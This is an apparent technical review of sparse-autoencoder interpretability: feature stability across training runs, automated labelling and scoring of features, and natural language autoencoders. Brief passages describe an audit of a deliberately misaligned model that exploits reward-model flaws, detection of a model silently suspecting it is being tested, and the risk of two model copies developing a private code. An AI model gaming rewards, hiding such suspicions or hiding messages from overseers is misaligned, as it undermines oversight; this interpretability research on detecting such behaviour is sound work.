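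Features that fire often usually appeared in both dictionaries, which fits the Arabic-script feature's close match in a second model. But many of the features that appeared in only one dictionary were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest feature in the other dictionary was unrelated. A single run therefore misses many interpretable features that another run would find.

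Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirmed this on GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 features. In their main TopK experiment, they trained 96 autoencoders and calculated how often each feature of one had a match in the others, counting two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%.

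| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU with L1) | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The first two rows have nearly the same reconstruction accuracy, so better reconstruction alone can't explain why TopK is less stable. These numbers look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models and layers, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder rows to match.

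Unstable features mattered less on average. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. The team removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

Individual unstable features rarely recurred, but the unstable features of different dictionaries occupied a similar region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main dimensions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features and used them to approximate another's. This worked almost as well as using the second dictionary's own main dimensions. The region is large, with an effective number of dimensions about 60% that of the full space, but the result does suggest that different runs divide up similar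 information in different ways.

In a synthetic experiment, researchers generated vectors from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions crowded into a single plane. Features for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while features for the crowded 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding can therefore cause instability, but the experiment doesn't show that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

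### More data and pooled runs

With more training data, the share of unstable features in GPT-2 fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction came close to the reference after 25 million tokens or fewer, but matching its features took much more data. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Because returns diminish mainly in reconstruction, a researcher who stops training when reconstruction error levels off may get features that more data would have changed. More data did not reliably reduce absorption.

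Another way to reduce instability is to combine training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with the features most likely to recur. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder and had far fewer unstable features. However, this method requires several training runs to produce one dictionary. Barez and colleagues recommend at least reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction.

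### One direction that dominates the rest

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced some of the most visible instability to massive activations, a known peculiarity of transformers in which a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first in a text. Attention heads attend to these tokens when no other token is relevant. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, these activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component.

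An autoencoder can rebuild a vector along this direction in many ways. For example, one feature with direction (1, 0) and activity 12 rebuilds the vector (12, 0) exactly. So do two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with activity 10, because their second coordinates cancel. Infinitely many other pairs also work. A TopK autoencoder has the same loss for all of these solutions if k allows two active features, so the choice depends on the seed. An L1 penalty favors the single feature, because its total activity is 12 and that of the pair above is 20.

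Ablation makes the paired features look very important. Removing one of the two leaves the other's second coordinate uncancelled, so the reconstruction becomes (6, −8) or (6, 8), with a large error in a coordinate that should be zero. Delisle and Tan found that this loss of cancellation accounts for 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the most important features in the four models they checked.

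Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features matter more in the same model. Both findings can hold because the features that build the dominant direction make up only about 1% of the dictionary and hardly affect an average over random samples. Across the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan also found that important features were slightly more likely to recur. The problem is worst for researchers who study only the top-ranked features, as is common.

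Massive activations also inflate the usual measure of accuracy, the share of variance explained. Dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but only about 0.11% of that total lies outside the dominant direction, and the dictionaries left 33% of this remainder unexplained.

The repair is to remove the dominant direction from the vectors before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the others. The share of all features that recur stayed between 44% and 68%, so the repair makes importance rankings trustworthy but doesn't solve instability in general. The two Gemma models, where the direction is less dominant, did not have the ranking problem.

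### Concepts that need more than one dimension

The repairs above rely on each concept having a single direction, but some concepts need more than one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Changing the position on the circle also changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Locating a day on the circle takes two coordinates, because most positions along any single direction correspond to two different points on the circle.

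An autoencoder can represent the circle of days of the week with seven features, one per day, spaced about 51 degrees apart. Each feature would look monosemantic and have a correct label, such as "Monday". But the order of the days would be visible only in the angles between the features' directions, not in their activations or labels.

The autoencoder could also use four features, pointing up, down, left and right in the plane of the circle. These rebuild every point exactly with at most two active, and so do the same four features rotated by any angle. If a TopK autoencoder allows two active features, its training objective would not favor one angle over another. Two runs could then find eight different directions in the same plane, none of which represents a day. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues make a similar but more general argument in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026),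 where a manifold is a curve or surface along which a concept varies. Gerasimov and colleagues summarize the argument as saying that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of features, so we should expect differences between seeds.

One response is to analyze features in groups. Lamsiyah and colleagues list several recent methods that model subspaces or manifolds instead of separate directions. They note that the usefulness of these methods depends on whether the groups capture the distinction a researcher wants to study. A plane represents the days of the week more faithfully than seven directions do, but a short label is not enough to describe it.

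### Structure in the reconstruction error

An autoencoder's features don't fully rebuild the original activation vector. Delisle and Tan cite work by Engels and colleagues showing that a linear function of that vector can predict much of the error. Random noise could not be predicted this way, so the autoencoder must be making systematic errors that need explaining.

An autoencoder's error can be linearly predictable without containing undiscovered concepts. If the autoencoder's only fault were shrinking every vector to 90% of its true length, the error would always be a tenth of the original vector, and a linear function would predict it perfectly. Missing features would also make the error predictable, as would concepts that a few directions represent badly. The language switch that Qian and Scherrer could not reproduce with dictionary features is stronger evidence that something important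 can be missing.

Even with 64 active features, Delisle and Tan's standard autoencoders still left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Their dictionaries were small, with only four times as many features as dimensions, so larger ones would probably explain more.

### Is there one right dictionary?

These failures make it unclear whether a model has a single correct set of features. Such a set should be complete, and its features should be atomic, meaning that they don't break down into simpler ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) tested both properties.

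To test whether a dictionary of features was complete, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. Others could only replace existing features that behaved similarly. According to Bussmann and colleagues, only about a third of the features in a dictionary twice the size were of the first kind. To test whether features could be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, and it split many of them into simpler parts. In related work that Chanin and colleagues describe, a feature for Einstein split into parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask and colleagues advise researchers either to look for the right units with other methods or to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

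Absorption may explain part of the second result. A feature that has absorbed "starts with E" points partly along the "starts with E" direction, so a second autoencoder should find that direction in the feature. Features in Matryoshka dictionaries overlap less and are less affected by this test, which suggests that some of the composite structure comes from the training method rather than the model.

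Paulo and Belrose take their results as evidence that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses. On this view, two dictionaries can differ without either being wrong. Peng and colleagues argue instead that the true features exist and autoencoders find them imperfectly.

Their theory assumes that every activation vector is an exact sum of a few atomic features. They prove that, if the data are varied enough, any smaller dictionary that rebuilds every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the atomic features will still learn the most common ones, given suitable sparsity and data. Dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different text, should therefore agree on common features.

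Both predictions were fairly accurate. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components, a classical alternative without sparsity, overlapped by at most 15%.

The theory also accounts for one of the strongest observations against it, that larger dictionaries share a smaller percentage of their features between seeds. The theory guarantees only that the most common features recur, and under a typical distribution of frequencies, the number of these features grows more slowly than the dictionary. The percentage of shared features could therefore fall while their number rises. Stronger evidence against the theory would be that this number stops growing, or that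 common features fail to recur.

But agreement between dictionaries does not prove that the model uses the features they contain. Absorption lowers the loss in every run, so every run may learn the same combined direction for "short" and the same gap in "starts with S". The high stability of L1 autoencoders therefore does not rule out that they make the same errors each time. The theory's starting assumption is also doubtful for language models, given the circular concepts and the large unexplained remainder. Peng and colleagues tested it only on embedding models.

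The evidence supports the first view for rare features and a weaker form of the second for common ones. Common features recur across seeds, sizes and training texts. This recurrence nearly disappears in a model with random weights, so it must depend on something the model has learned. Whether a rare feature appears often depends on the seed. A convincing label doesn't help to distinguish features that recur from those that don't, because many features that appear in only one run also have convincing labels.

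## Writing a label automatically

People are too slow to label every feature, so researchers use a language model, called the explainer, to write the labels. Most of them follow a procedure from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023), which used GPT-4 to label single neurons a few months before the two founding studies of sparse autoencoders.

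### Labels for every neuron in GPT-2 XL

The model they studied, GPT-2 XL, has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in total. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), who tried to improve the procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe it as follows:

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and record every neuron's activation on every token.
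2. For each neuron, pick the five excerpts that contain its highest activations.
3. Write out each excerpt as a list, with one token per line and the neuron's activation beside it.
4. Show GPT-4 a few worked examples for other neurons, then these lists, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.

Class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), *Automated Interpretability*, give slightly different numbers, with 50,000 texts and the top 20 for each neuron.

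Bills and colleagues then scored each label by how well another model could use it to predict the neuron's activations, with 1 as a perfect score. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had a label that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. A 2023 audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found serious errors even in the labels with the highest confidence.

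Part of the problem was that no short description covers a neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. Bills and colleagues also tried labelling directions. They started from a random direction in one layer, had GPT-4 label it, and adjusted the direction to bring its activity closer to what the label predicted. Atkinson and Feucht report that after several rounds the directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. The high score shows that GPT-4 could write a good label when there was a simple pattern to describe. It is not evidence that GPT-2 uses these directions, because they were adjusted to fit their labels.

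The format of the excerpts matters less than one might expect. Writing an activity number after every token makes the text four times as long and brought the average prompt to 2,338 tokens. Lee and colleagues instead used the plain excerpt, followed by a list of the tokens in the top tenth of activity. This cut the average prompt to 959 tokens, which would save about 424 million tokens when labelling all of GPT-2 XL's neurons.

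Five of the study's authors then rated labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the shorter format raised the average from 3.49 to 4.31. With GPT-4, the averages were 4.37 and 4.40, too close to tell the formats apart. GPT-3.5 apparently had trouble finding the text among the numbers, and GPT-4 gained little from having them.

### One feature, from excerpts to label

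Suppose an autoencoder has learned a feature for things that happen later than planned. Nobody knows this yet. The researcher has only excerpts like these, with activity on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Excerpt | Most active token | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Our flight was delayed by four hours | delayed | 10 |
| All departures are delayed because of fog | delayed | 9 |
| The 8:15 train is running late again | late | 9 |
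| The court postponed the hearing until May | postponed | 5 |
| The band pushed back the release of its album | back | 4 |
| The new bridge is two years behind schedule | behind | 3 |
| A portrait of the late king hung in the hall | none | 0 |
| The flight was smooth and the crew friendly | none | 0 |

From only the top three excerpts, the explainer could sensibly write the label "delays to flights and trains", which fits all three. But this label is too narrow, and a reader who relied on it would expect the feature not to activate on the court hearing. The next three excerpts show that travel is incidental, so with them the explainer can write "events happening later than planned".

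The two excerpts with no activity also help narrow the label. The one about a smooth flight rules out "air and rail travel", which would otherwise fit the top three excerpts as well as a label about delays. Because the feature is also inactive on the excerpt about the late king, it doesn't respond to the word "late" in every sense.

Five excerpts contain only a tiny sample of a feature's firings. The 60,000 excerpts contain 3.84 million tokens, so a feature that fires on one token in a thousand fires 3,840 times. If each of the five excerpts contains one firing, the explainer receives 0.13% of them, and they are the strongest ones.

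To measure how often an explainer is right, researchers need units whose meaning they already know. Atkinson and Feucht describe such a test of SASC, a method by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues that uses a language model to summarize the short phrases that most activate a unit. Singh's team built artificial units that respond to a chosen concept, such as mathematics or sarcasm, and SASC recovered the concept 88% of the time. With a narrower collection of text or a lot of added noise, it recovered the concept about 67% of the time. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these figures are too high, because the phrases came from the same dataset as the concepts. Real features also may not match any concept a person would choose.

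### Which excerpts to show

When Bricken and colleagues had Claude label features, they gave it examples from each feature's whole range of activity, random passages, and passages in which the tokens that most strongly activate the feature appeared in other contexts. The last kind helps an explainer distinguish a feature for a word from a feature for that word in a particular setting, as the late king does in the example above.

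Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues later extended the procedure to millions of features, and they too sampled across the range of activity. They found that labels written from the strongest examples alone are specific but miss much of what activates the feature. Labels written from a wider sample cover more of it but sometimes describe the strongest examples less well.

Weak examples also fit a single concept less well, as with the Arabic-script feature, so an explainer given mostly weak examples would have to ignore many of them or write a vague label. The right mixture of strong and weak examples depends on the label's purpose. Someone who wants to use the feature as a detector needs to know about its weak activations, because they can cause false alarms, but they matter less to someone who only wants to know what the feature means at full strength.

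Labels can also be too broad. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Neuronpedia. One feature is labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but its strongest activation is always on the word "forever". Another is labelled "energetic social activities and atmospheres", but its strongest activation is always on "lively", whether the word describes a debate, a place or a piece of music. In both cases, the explainer described the general idea behind a word when the evidence supported only the word. Excerpts containing "eternal" or "energetic" that did not activate the features would have exposed the mistake.

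A correct label can still be of little use if it fits many features. The explainer normally labels one feature at a time, without examples from the others. Of the three base64 features that Bricken and colleagues found, for example, one fired mainly on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that decode to ordinary text. "Base64 strings" would be a correct label for all three. As dictionaries grow and features split, more labels will probably have this fault unless the explainer also receives examples from neighbouring features.

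### Evidence from the output

Excerpts show when a feature activates but not what it does. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might indicate that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and the excerpts would look the same in both cases.

A feature's logit weights can help the explainer write a label. The researcher gives the explainer the tokens whose scores the feature raises most and asks what they have in common. Calculating one feature's weights takes about as much arithmetic as the model's final step for a single token, and it requires no text.

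Some of the features for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found show what this adds. Four of them fire on "the" in technical writing, so the excerpts that activate them most strongly look similar. But each feature raises the probability of different next words. The general one raises "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem", while a more specialized one raises "dataset" and "classifier". A third raises "quotient" and "subgroup", and a fourth raises "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". An explainer given these lists could label the features as "the" in mathematics generally, machine learning, abstract algebra and field theory, respectively.

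Steering includes a feature's effects through later layers, which logit weights leave out. The researcher adds the feature's direction to the activation vectors for some neutral prompts and gives the explainer the tokens that become more likely. This requires extra runs of the model for every feature, and the result depends on how strongly the researcher steers.

Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested both kinds of output evidence in 2025. Labels based on outputs described a feature's effects better than labels based on excerpts, which often missed them. Combining outputs and excerpts gave the best predictions of both what activates a feature and what the feature does. The logit weights take so little compute that there seems little reason to leave them out.

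Working from weights alone, as Liu and Deng did, is riskier, because only about a quarter of the features in their two Gemma models passed the test of coherent effects. For many of the others, an explainer would have received a list of tokens with nothing obvious in common, and explainers tend to write a label even for lists like that.

### Testing a label and revising it

A researcher who had written the label "delays to flights and trains" might next test a sentence about a postponed court hearing. If the label were right, the feature would be inactive on that sentence. Its activity would instead be 5, so the researcher would widen the label. Bills and colleagues automated this step. They asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its own label, ran them through GPT-2, and had GPT-4 revise the label based on the activations. This raised the scores but required two more calls to GPT-4 and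 another run of GPT-2. In 2025, George Ma and colleagues also tried to falsify labels, this time for sparse autoencoder features, where their main concern was overly broad labels.

An agent can repeat the cycle as often as necessary. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an early example for vision models. It uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to investigate a neuron by writing small programs. It can look up the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a text prompt, edit an image to change one detail, and log the result of each experiment before planning the next. On artificial neurons with known meanings, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to those of MILAN, an earlier method that writes a label in one step. They also slightly preferred MAIA's labels to those written by people with the same tools.

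In SAGE (Jiaojiao Han and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposes labels for the features of a language model's sparse autoencoder, tests the labels against the features' activations and refines them.

Experiments are most useful when the excerpts don't show the pattern. Bricken and colleagues at first saw no rule for when the third base64 feature fired. Then they noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They decoded the top examples for all three features, and only the third feature's examples contained readable text. An explainer that reads the excerpts once would probably label the feature "base64", but an agent that can run Python could decode them and find the more specific pattern, as the researchers did.

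The drawback of using an agent is the number of model calls. If an agent needs ten calls to a large model for each feature, labelling a dictionary of 65,536 features takes more than 650,000 calls. For now, it is sensible to label the whole dictionary with a single prompt per feature and use the agent only for the few features that matter to a particular investigation.

### Having a model read the direction

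All of these methods infer a feature's meaning only from what goes in and what comes out. A language model already works with such vectors, so another approach is to have the model describe them. In 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE did this by inserting an activation vector into a prompt in place of an ordinary token's vector. Neither method needed any training, but models are not very good at this task without it. When Meng and colleagues gave features in a similar way to a version of Gemma 3 27B that had not been trained for the task, its descriptions agreed with the existing label about 2% of the time.

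Their method, SAEVerbalizer, trains the model for the task. The prompt is the same for every feature and simply asks for a description. At a chosen layer, the method changes the activation vector h of each token in one part of the prompt to

h + αnv

where v is the feature's direction, n is the average length of the activation vectors in that part of the prompt, and α sets the relative strength. The default is α = 0.2, so if the vectors have an average length of 50, the method adds a vector of length 10. The remaining layers process the result, and the model writes its description.

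During training, the model learns to reproduce a known label for each feature. Meng and colleagues took labels from Neuronpedia and had a language model discard those that were vague or poorly supported by their excerpts. They trained only the layers after the point of injection, so that the feature's direction kept its original meaning.

They then tested the model on features it had not seen. A judge model checked whether each new description agreed with the feature's Neuronpedia label. The table gives the percentage that agreed for three sets of test features. Two sets are random samples, one with the same quality filter as the training labels and one with a stricter filter. The third also uses the stricter filter but contains only features from the beginning of the dictionary, whose order matters because Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training.

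| Trained model and features | Standard filter | Strict filter | Strict filter, early features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B model, no training | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 27B model, 1,500 labels | 36.4 | 41.3 | 74.0 |
| 27B model, 48,000 labels | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |
| Same model, another dictionary for the same layer | 64.4 | 65.9 | 56.5 |
| 1B model on its own features | 17.6 | 14.7 | 35.5 |
| 27B model on the 1B model's features | 18.2 | 17.4 | 39.0 |
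| 4B model on its own features | 37.6 | 39.4 | 56.0 |
| 27B model on the 4B model's features | 32.8 | 32.1 | 49.0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 1,500 training labels. Performance was generally better at earlier layers. With 12,000 training labels, agreement under the standard filter was 48.1% at layer 16 of the 27B model and 24.5% at layer 53. Agreement may be lower at layer 53 because fewer layers remain to turn the direction into words. Each layer has its own dictionary, so the features at layer 53 may also be harder to describe.

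Meng and colleagues had a larger model describe a smaller model's features, which required translating directions between their activation spaces. They ran the same text through both models and trained a simple adapter, Wx + b, to predict the larger model's activation vectors from the smaller model's. A feature's direction v becomes Wv, and the constant b drops out because it shifts every vector by the same amount. Training the adapter takes no labels, but matching the activation vectors token by token was easy here because the models share a tokenizer. The 27B model described the 1B model's features slightly better than the 1B model did, but it described the 4B model's features worse than the 4B model did.

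These percentages measure agreement with labels that an explainer wrote from top examples, and those labels can be wrong. In the "forever" example above, the trained model wrote the better label, "forever", but a strict judge might have counted it as a disagreement. The test features had also passed a quality filter, so the results don't show what the model writes about a feature with no clear meaning.

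The "unseen" test features may also closely resemble features in the training set. The 48,000 training features are about 18% of a dictionary of 262,000, and large dictionaries contain many similar features. The second dictionary comes from the same layer and probably has many of the same features, so its test features may resemble training features too. Meng and colleagues did not report how agreement varies with the distance to the nearest training feature.

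One of their experiments suggests that the model does more than look up neighbours. When they injected directions for river names and overflowing together, it wrote "river overflow". Directions for enthusiasm and coffee gave "love of coffee". These are selected examples, and all the results come from single training runs on one family of models.

Once the model is trained, labelling a new feature is faster because it takes only one short prompt, with no search through a large collection of text. But the training labels still have to come from the older procedure, so the model may learn the explainer's systematic errors.

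### Describing a whole activation vector

Every method described so far needs a dictionary first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces one that does not. A natural language autoencoder describes a complete activation vector in a few short paragraphs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns by compressing the vector and rebuilding it, but the compressed form is English text instead of a list of active features.

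The system consists of two modified copies of the language model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives the activation vector in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes the description. The reconstructor produces an estimate of the original vector from the description alone. It contains the model's layers up to the one the vector came from, followed by a learned linear map and offset.

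Untrained copies don't work, because the verbalizer has never received a mid-layer vector as input and writes nonsense. The team therefore began with ordinary supervised training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activation vectors, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vectors from the summaries. After this training, the pair typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance.

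The main training then repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of activation vectors from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each vector.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild the vector from each description, and measure the squared error.
4. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, so that descriptions with lower errors become more likely.
5. Adjust the reconstructor by gradient descent, to lower its errors on the same descriptions.

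Suppose the verbalizer writes four descriptions of one vector, and their reconstruction errors are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Training makes the last two descriptions more likely because their errors are below the average of 0.45, and it makes the first two less likely. Nobody has to judge which description is correct. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a post for general readers, says that a good explanation is one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

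This standard doesn't require readable English, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In early runs without the supervised stage, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. A penalty for drifting too far from the style of Claude's summaries helps prevent this. To check for hidden codes in the finished systems, the team paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

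The finished systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activation vectors from three Claude models. Their descriptions also became more informative during training, as measured by tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On one classification test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

The descriptions contain many false statements. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat throughout training. Statements about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations. Statements were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for recurring themes and treating anything more specific as a hypothesis.

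A natural language autoencoder's descriptions can express ideas for which a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has no feature. In one test, an auditing agent had to work out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved strangely. The model had learned to exploit flaws that it believed exist in reward models, which grade answers during training. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions sometimes included the underlying idea, and agents that used them could find the cause without access to the model's training data. The comparison somewhat favours the natural language autoencoder, because its two halves began as copies of the misaligned model and may already have contained the relevant knowledge.

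It also takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Each description then takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce 5 million tokens of text. By contrast, a sparse autoencoder feature needs a label only once, and the autoencoder can then detect that feature in any number of tokens with little computation.

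### Does the text explain anything?

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the standard itself in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that a description can pick out an activation vector and still be wrong about what that vector does in the model.

The training doesn't check whether each claim in a description is true. For example, a description might say that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news doesn't change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words move the reconstructed vector.

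Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single statements from descriptions and found that removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, although the difference was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of these statements were about the input text, not what the model was doing with it. They also point out that false statements related to the text mattered more than unrelated false ones. We would expect this if the reconstruction depends on closeness to the right topic, and truth helps only because true statements tend to be close.

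Editing the descriptions gives a stronger answer. The description of one of Claude Opus 4.6's activation vectors correctly stated that the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words to match, and rebuilt vectors from both versions. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation vector. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time, so the words in the description correspond to something that affects the output. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that the evidence comes from the steering experiment, and that the reconstruction score would have been just as high for an inaccurate word that mapped to the same region.

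Both sides agree that researchers should check descriptions by other means, but they disagree about how much that helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to detect when a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Nobody can observe this suspicion directly, so they compared situations and found that the descriptions mentioned it more often when the model had more reason to suspect a test. Šekrst and Geld respond that a state that only tracks whether a prompt looks artificial would show the same pattern. They argue that independent checks are hardest to find in the cases where people most want to use the method.

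The objection is right about what the score can prove, but it doesn't show how often the descriptions are wrong about a model's processing. That depends on how the verbalizer behaves in practice, and the deletion experiment excluded claims about processing. Much of the objection also applies to ordinary feature labels. A label written from excerpts identifies when a feature fires, and OpenAI warned in its 2023 summary that such labels describe a correlation. A researcher can test a feature's label by switching off that feature, but no one can tell which part of an activation vector led to a given sentence in a description.

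Šekrst and Geld propose a check that uses the reconstructor to avoid this problem. A researcher changes one claim in a description and rebuilds the vector from each version. If the two vectors are the same, the reconstruction score does not support the claim, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If they differ, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies.

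## Scoring a label

A label is useful only if a reader can tell from it which text will activate the feature. Researchers therefore test labels on text that the explainer did not receive. In most tests, another language model, called the scorer, uses the label to predict the feature's activity. This lets researchers check millions of labels, but a label can score highly and still be wrong about much of what its feature does.

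### Simulation

Bills and colleagues used a method called simulation to score GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The scorer reads a label and an excerpt and predicts how active the neuron is on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activities. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and close to 0 if the label doesn't help the scorer predict the activity.

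A label that is too narrow can score almost as well as the correct one, as the eight excerpts for the delay feature in the previous section show. If every word is one token and only the word listed for each excerpt is active, a simple scorer given the correct label, "events happening later than planned", might predict 10 for each of the six active words and 0 for everything else. The correlation would be 0.92. Given the label "delays to flights and trains", the scorer would predict 10 for the three words about travel and 0 for the court hearing, the album and the bridge, and the correlation would be 0.91. The narrow label leaves out half of the firings, but the correlation barely drops because those firings are weak and the scorer overestimates them when given the correct label.

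Simulation is also expensive because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that simulating 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000. The method requires the probabilities the scorer gives to its possible answers, which not every company provides. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write their labels but used GPT-3.5 as the scorer because OpenAI's public interface didn't return these probabilities for GPT-4.

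### Yes-or-no questions

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the numbers with simpler questions. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. With the narrow label for the delay feature, it would accept three of the six activating passages and reject both non-activating ones. These success rates, 50% and 100%, average 75%. The correct label would get 100%, so the narrow label's error is much easier to see with detection than with simulation.

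*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports detection as an AUC, which is the probability that a random activating passage ranks above a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. If the scorer answers only yes or no, the AUC equals the average of the two success rates, so the narrow label would get 0.75.

In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages in which some tokens are marked, and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature. For the delay feature, a correct mark in "The 8:15 train is running late again" would be on "late", not "train". Fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores more closely than the other scores do. According to Paulo and colleagues, this is because features are inactive on most tokens, so the main task in simulation is finding the few active ones.

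A label can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If a label lists words such as "late", "back" and "behind" but not the context they need, the scorer can still find the right tokens in a passage about a delay, which is the fuzzing test. In detection, it would wrongly accept "She came back for her coat". *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that high detection and low fuzzing scores suggest a label that names the right subject but not the tokens that matter.

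The embedding score is computed without a scorer. A separate model turns the label and each passage into vectors, and the score is the AUC of their cosine similarities. This takes little computation, but it probably works badly for labels about spelling and grammar. For example, the label "words that start with S" is not close in meaning to a passage that contains "short".

| Score | Question | Answers for a 64-token excerpt | Main blind spot |
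|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active is the feature on each token? | 64 | Errors about weak or rare activations |
| Detection | Does this passage activate the feature? | 1 | Which tokens are responsible |
| Fuzzing | Are the right tokens marked? | 1 | The context those tokens need |
| Embedding | How similar are the label and the passage? | None from a scorer | Patterns of spelling and grammar |

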